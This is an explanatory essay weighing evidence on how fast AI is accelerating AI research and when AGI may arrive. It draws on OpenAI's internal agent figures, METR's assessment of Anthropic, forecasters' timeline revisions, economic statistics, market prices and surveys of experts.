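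*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research inside laboratories, because they mostly test software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as data on how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes important decisions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published some figures of this kind, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

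### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate, and it allows people to intervene. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

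A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), divides the measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs have grown fastest. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The agent total includes time spent on work that led nowhere.

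OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more of every kind of work to agents, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI's measures of research output include code, experiments and scores on a capabilities index. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

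The most direct measure is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were independently completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, and agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

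The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, the figure overstates how well agents would do on other research tasks. The rise in success rates is also hard to interpret. Researchers may have learned to avoid requests that fail, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. Or they may have started delegating harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Assigning tasks to agents at random would remove the effect of these choices.

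### Internal tasks and benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons METR would be expected to find. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

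Naam's post responds to three objections. The first is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The second is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. The third is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible.

Even a small share of impossible requests would greatly shorten the task horizon measured at 80% success. Suppose that 10% of requests can't succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the odds of success halve when task length doubles, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's tests, the impossible requests cut the measured horizon in half. If 19.4% of requests were impossible, that alone would produce a 33-fold gap. At 20%, an agent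 would have to succeed on every possible request to reach 80% overall.

A difference in how people time the tasks could also explain much of the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the software. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume a researcher who knows the project, adjusting for this would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

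These objections weaken the case that METR has misjudged what models can do on its own tasks. They are a weaker defence of forecasts that treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to take over days of work in a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, and an agent that fails at an impossible request still wastes their time. The internal figures are therefore more relevant for estimating how much AI speeds up research.

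### Why ten times the code is not ten times the progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend five of them writing code and five waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. AI then makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes half a week, but the experiments still take five, so the project takes 5.5 weeks and the overall speed-up is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the original work *g* times as fast,

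overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The last column shows that the work AI can't speed up limits the overall speed-up, however good AI becomes at everything else. But the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of project. If code becomes much quicker to write, they can switch to projects that need more code and fewer experiments, or test their ideas more carefully before using scarce chips. The true speed-up could then be larger than the formula predicts.

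Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate the effect on research. All the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, in which case the eightfold increase overstates the gain.

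People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it raised the value of their work only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter test. Under this test, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Even a real fourfold gain wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because Anthropic would have no more chips than before.

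### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Because of these complications, the pace of improvement in the models is better evidence than the amount of code. METR studied that pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

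METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

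The same scores also fit a less dramatic account, in which part of the gain was a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress returned to its old rate after the jump, but unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. A forecaster who treats such a jump as part of a lasting trend will expect AGI too soon.

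The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. The one-off boost from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist describes could explain it. OpenAI got a similar boost in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused that boost. If Anthropic's faster progress has the same cause, it is not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

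Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for judging whether the acceleration can last. METR disclosed the redactions and said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but less than a result other researchers can check.

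Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put the speed-up just below a factor of two and added that it could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

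The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, hadn't seen the redacted evidence but judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure.

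### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone. A company would reach it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's earliest, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

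They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet an economic definition of AGI that leaves out physical work.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly this figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. In response, they tried several new ways of forecasting the date.

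| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
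| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on Anthropic's data, and all assume that recent trends continue. The February date also moved later when the group required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

METR's assessment is stronger evidence about when AI will automate AI research than about what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to still more capable AI. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace of research rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. In the formula above, for example, if AI could speed up less than half of the work, it could not double the pace. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the loop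 later.

Lifland and colleagues say their argument depends on METR being right. They warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them and that their own hurried modelling may contain errors. Someone relying on public evidence also has to take the bottom of METR's range seriously. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress about 1.2-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3-fold this year, according to Mowshowitz, so that result would have surprised few people. Anyone who gives this possibility real weight should change their forecast less than the AI Futures Project did.

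## Employment, productivity and market prices

If AI were replacing people across the economy, official statistics would eventually show employment falling in the affected occupations, output per hour growing faster than usual, and workers receiving a smaller share of income. These statistics cover far more work than trials such as the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, and no developer can tune a model to improve them. But they describe the last of RAND's three stages, social change, and many things besides AI affect them.

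### From a capable system to a statistic

Suppose an AI system can settle ordinary insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. To adopt it, an insurer has to check its security, connect it to old databases and perhaps persuade a regulator. The insurer then has to reorganise, because customers will wait nearly as long as before if a supervisor still reviews every claim.

Even when the new process works, the insurer may stop replacing clerks who leave instead of dismissing anyone, so employment falls over several years. The gain may not show up in output figures either. If the clerks use their spare time to investigate suspicious claims, the insurer settles the same number of claims in the same number of hours, and measured productivity stays flat. If competition later forces the insurer to lower its premiums, it is difficult for statisticians to work out how much of the fall in revenue reflects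 lower prices and how much reflects less service.

Whether anyone notices AI's effect on productivity depends on how quickly it happens. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 20% of all working hours. That saves 10% of hours, so output per hour rises by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9). This adds 3.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it happens over three years, but only half a point, which is easy to miss, if it happens over 20.

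Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) often cited factory electrification as a reason to expect a long delay. The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electrification was slow to raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production, in cheaper single-storey buildings. But few would abandon a usable factory to do this. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, and productivity surged only in the 1920s.

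AI could spread faster because it runs on computers that most offices already have, and a developer can improve it for every customer at once. New firms can also organise their work around AI from the start. Individuals have taken it up quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that almost half of American workers use it. Yet Karger and colleagues report an estimate that generative AI assisted only 3.35% of working hours in 2024. Many people were using it, but apparently for a small part of their work. Fast software delivery shortens the first step, adoption, but may do little to speed up reorganisation.

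### The American figures in late 2026

The American economy grew by about 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credits consumer spending, software and the construction of AI infrastructure for the upward revision from 3.4%.

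Building data centres raises GDP before the AI has done any work, even if the data centres later stand idle. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. Not all of this adds to American output, because statisticians count imported chips as investment and then subtract them as imports. The spending is also evidence of what companies expect, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as an informed bet by people with money at stake. But companies would build just as many data centres if their expectations of AI were wrong.

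Quarterly growth is also noisy. It was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Published figures are revised too. The Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* put growth in that quarter at 1.5%, and the Bureau then raised it to 2.2%. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports estimates of 2.9% growth in the fourth quarter, based on incomplete data.

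Automation should affect productivity more directly. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, revised this to 2.4%. Both figures are close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but better equipment and a shift towards high-output industries can also raise productivity. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours stayed the same. Automation could cause this, but so could a temporary surge in demand that firms met with existing staff.

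Labour's share of income has moved furthest from its historical range. Between July and September, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, the share of business output paid to workers, which was 52.7%, the lowest since 1947.

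A fall in labour's share of income could be an early sign of automation, but the boom in data-centre investment can also lower the share by itself. Suppose workers receive $50 of every $100 of income, and chipmakers then earn an extra $1 in profit from selling to data centres. Labour's share falls to 49.5% (50 ÷ 101), although no worker has been replaced by a machine or had their pay cut. Buying computers that last only a few years also lowers labour's share of gross income, because gross income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out. Greater market power for firms or weaker bargaining by workers would lower the share as well.

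### Young workers in exposed occupations

National averages can hide large effects on small groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such effects in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment by age.

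Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

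Firms mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly as an aid. One would expect this pattern if AI can replace what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job.

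Other explanations are possible, and the team tested several by comparing the most and least exposed groups. Employment growth among young workers differed by 17.9 percentage points between the two groups.

| Rival explanation | Result after allowing for it |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates hurt these occupations more | The gap is 17.8 points |
| Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic | The gap is similar without technology firms or computer occupations |
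| Remote work makes young staff less attractive to hire | The gap is 15.2 or 17.3 points, depending on the measure of remote work |
| Something else harmed jobs for graduates | The gap is 9.1 points |

The last result is hard to interpret. Allowing for education removes a false effect of AI if the pandemic damaged students' education, but it removes part of the real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university. The remote-work result is also disputed, because a study using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work accounted for much of the pattern.

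The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–2019 position relative to the others, and they kept falling for more than three years. A larger concern is that the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points in a national government survey, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them.

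Other studies make different comparisons and find little effect. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found similar declines among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. That counts against AI as the cause, although a firm might hire fewer graduates because it expects to adopt AI later. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in America was broadly stable. Both studies date from 2025, before the most capable agents existed.

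These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, that would be only about 1% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 19%). The mix of occupations could therefore look stable even if new graduates had a much harder time finding work.

The shortfall in junior employment is only modest evidence that AGI is near. An AI that can do much of a junior employee's work could explain it, but narrower software could have the same effect on one kind of job. AGI in the economic sense would also threaten experienced workers, but in this sample their employment in occupations exposed to AI has held up.

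### What economists expect from rapid progress

Whether ordinary economic growth is evidence that AGI is not near depends on how much growth AGI would cause. Karger and colleagues put this question to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

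The survey described three levels of AI ability that might exist by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all freelance software jobs lasting a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs lasting five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which would meet most definitions of AGI. The economists' median forecasts for the American economy around 2030 were:

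| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth in output per hour | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour's share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% |

The growth figures are five-year averages, and they differ by only 1.3 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. Forecasts varied much more within each scenario than between scenarios. Differences between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for 5.1% of the total variance in growth forecasts for 2030.

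If the economists are right, a rough calculation shows that growth figures would be weak evidence for or against rapid progress. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario resemble a bell curve with a mean of about 3.4% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For the other two scenarios together, the mean is about 2.4% and the standard deviation 1.4 points. Five years of growth averaging 4.3% would then be about 1.6 times as likely under the rapid scenario as under the other two, which would raise the rapid scenario's probability from 14% to 21%. An average of 2.5% over five years would lower it from 14% to 9%. One quarter at 4.3% should change the estimate far less.

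The five-year averages cover 2025 to 2029, so most of that growth would come before AI reached the level described for the end of 2030. For 2045 to 2049, after the economy had many years to adapt, economists still expected only 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%. Some theorists think AGI could bring growth of around 30% a year. For someone who expects that to happen quickly, ordinary growth is strong evidence that AGI has not yet arrived.

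Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data they were shown. No economy has had AI like that in the rapid scenario, so past growth may be a poor guide. The forecasts show that economists would not be surprised by AGI alongside moderate growth, but the forecasts can't show whether the two would occur together.

### Interest rates

Investors can act on their expectations about AGI before it affects production. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to infer beliefs about AI from interest rates.

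Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today. So does someone who expects to be dead. If many people hold either belief, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In a simple model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of catastrophe + *c* × expected growth

The real rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and *c* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *c* is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, it is 11%. If they expect 2% growth and a 5% annual risk of catastrophe, it is 8%.

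Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or catastrophic, within about 30 years. They added that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting that rates would rise.

But low rates can't rule out a small probability of AGI. Suppose investors think growth will be either 2% or 10% a year from now on, with no risk of catastrophe. The same model then gives:

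| Probability of 10% growth | One-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The thirty-year rate rises less because a bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow and money stays scarce. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to the rate, and ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident AGI will arrive soon, though investors could still think there is a small chance of it.

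Workers who expect AGI to take away their wages might also save more, and if many do, interest rates fall. Traders who foresee AGI may not correct the market, because a bet on events 15 years away ties up their money and they could not collect their winnings after a catastrophe.

High interest rates would be no easier to interpret. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up even if they expect only moderately useful software. An ordinary bond's yield also reflects expected inflation, so anyone applying the argument has to use inflation-protected bonds. Consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8% higher than a year earlier.

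### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

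Investors could have sold because they thought AGI had become less likely. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $300 if AGI comes soon and $100 if it doesn't. At a 20% probability of AGI, a share is worth $140. A 12% fall brings it to about $123, which is what it would be worth if the probability dropped to about 12%. But the price would fall just as far if the probability stayed at 20% and investors expected 12% less profit whether or not AGI comes soon.

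Progress toward AGI can easily fail to raise profits. If several companies develop equally good systems, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. More efficient models could reduce demand for chips while bringing AGI closer. And if Chow, Halperin and Mazlish are right, expecting AGI raises real interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

The fall still matters for forecasts that assume spending on computing power will keep growing. If investors become less willing to finance data centres, effective compute will grow more slowly and AGI may arrive later. Existing systems could do the same things on 6 November as two days earlier, so the fall is better evidence about future funding than about current capabilities.

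### How long a missing effect remains weak evidence

If AI able to do most office work existed today, economic statistics might not show it for years. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that such AI already exists and, if it does, a 20% chance that it will clearly affect employment within a year. A year without a clear effect would lower her estimate that it existed only to about 17%. If she put the chance of a clear effect within five years at 70%, five years without one would lower her estimate from 20% to about 7%.

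Someone who expects AI to spread like other software should therefore revise their forecast sooner than someone who expects it to spread as slowly as electricity did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* may give both of them evidence earlier by tracking groups of workers whom AI is likely to affect first. The clearest sign that AI was replacing workers broadly would be falling employment among experienced staff at firms that had adopted AI, while those firms' output kept growing. By the time this appeared in national data, those employers would probably have known for months or years that the AI could do the work.

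## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Economic statistics may lag AGI by years, so many people ask experts for a date instead. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and their combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047. That year was calculated from their answers in several steps, so possibly none of them would have named it.

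### How answers become a date

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They then fitted a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, to each person's three points and averaged the curves year by year. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

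*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting curves to the forecasts and averaging them involve judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so fitting one treats someone who thinks machines may never do every job as expecting them to do so very late. If that person gave only a 20% chance within 50 years, the shape of the curve determines when their forecast reaches 50%.

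Suppose there are three respondents:

| | Chance by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Own 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 2030 |
| Ben | 5% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 2050 |
| Chloe | 0% | 1% | 5% | 40% | 2120 |
| Average | 18% | 39% | 51% | 77% | 2049 |

The median of the three dates is 2050, and the averaged curve gives almost the same result. Ana's and Chloe's dates are 90 years apart, but the median would also be 2050 if the three people had answered 2049, 2050 and 2051. If only Ben changed his date, to 2035, the median would move 15 years earlier.

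The average also gives an 18% chance by 2030, nearly all of it from Ana's forecast. Similarly, the 10% chance by 2027 in the 2023 survey could come mostly from a minority who thought machines were very close to outdoing people at everything.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% dates were:

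| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Respondents to the 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and respondents to the other two surveys put it more than 60 years after. Yet an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

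Sarma and colleagues say that the full-automation milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have thought about adoption anyway.

The preceding questions may also have affected the answers. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one especially hard job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI question didn't follow these questions. It also told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science, while the full automation question did not. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters.

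Even with the same milestone, the form of the question had a large effect. People asked to give years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. The survey assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

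These gaps suggest that most researchers don't have a settled date in mind and work one out while answering. The change between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But over that same year, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, moved only one year earlier on average.

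### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the Institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

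The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition sets a higher standard for the quality of the work than OpenAI's charter does, but it excludes physical work such as plumbing and most of nursing.

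The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median respondent in each group gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's view, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The experts put the chance by 2065 at 75% on the same condition, which makes the overall chance 60%. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, seven years after the median date of 2050.

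A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a system that exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A system that outperforms 90% of professionals could meet the definition in the main text but not the one in the footnote.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's November findings. Opinions had moved modestly since the previous summer. The panel rated AI on a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts raised their forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

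The Institute reported one early LEAP result misleadingly. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Expecting 23% of panelists to call progress rapid is different from thinking there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise no one will. Both would answer 23%, though the first thinks rapid progress won't happen. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report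 and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. By then the original version had spread, and a December summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats the "23% chance".

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued that another LEAP summary, a blog post by the Institute, left out important qualifications in the full report. The post covered when AI would beat superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

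### Who gets asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. This figure is the share of researchers who doubted scaling, not the probability that scaling will fail. Each of them could have answered "unlikely" while giving it a one-in-four chance of success. The question was also about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could doubt scaling and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years.

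Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey from late 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The result shows how worried researchers had become, but it gives little evidence about when AGI will arrive, since someone could hold that view because AGI seems close or because today's systems already seem dangerous.

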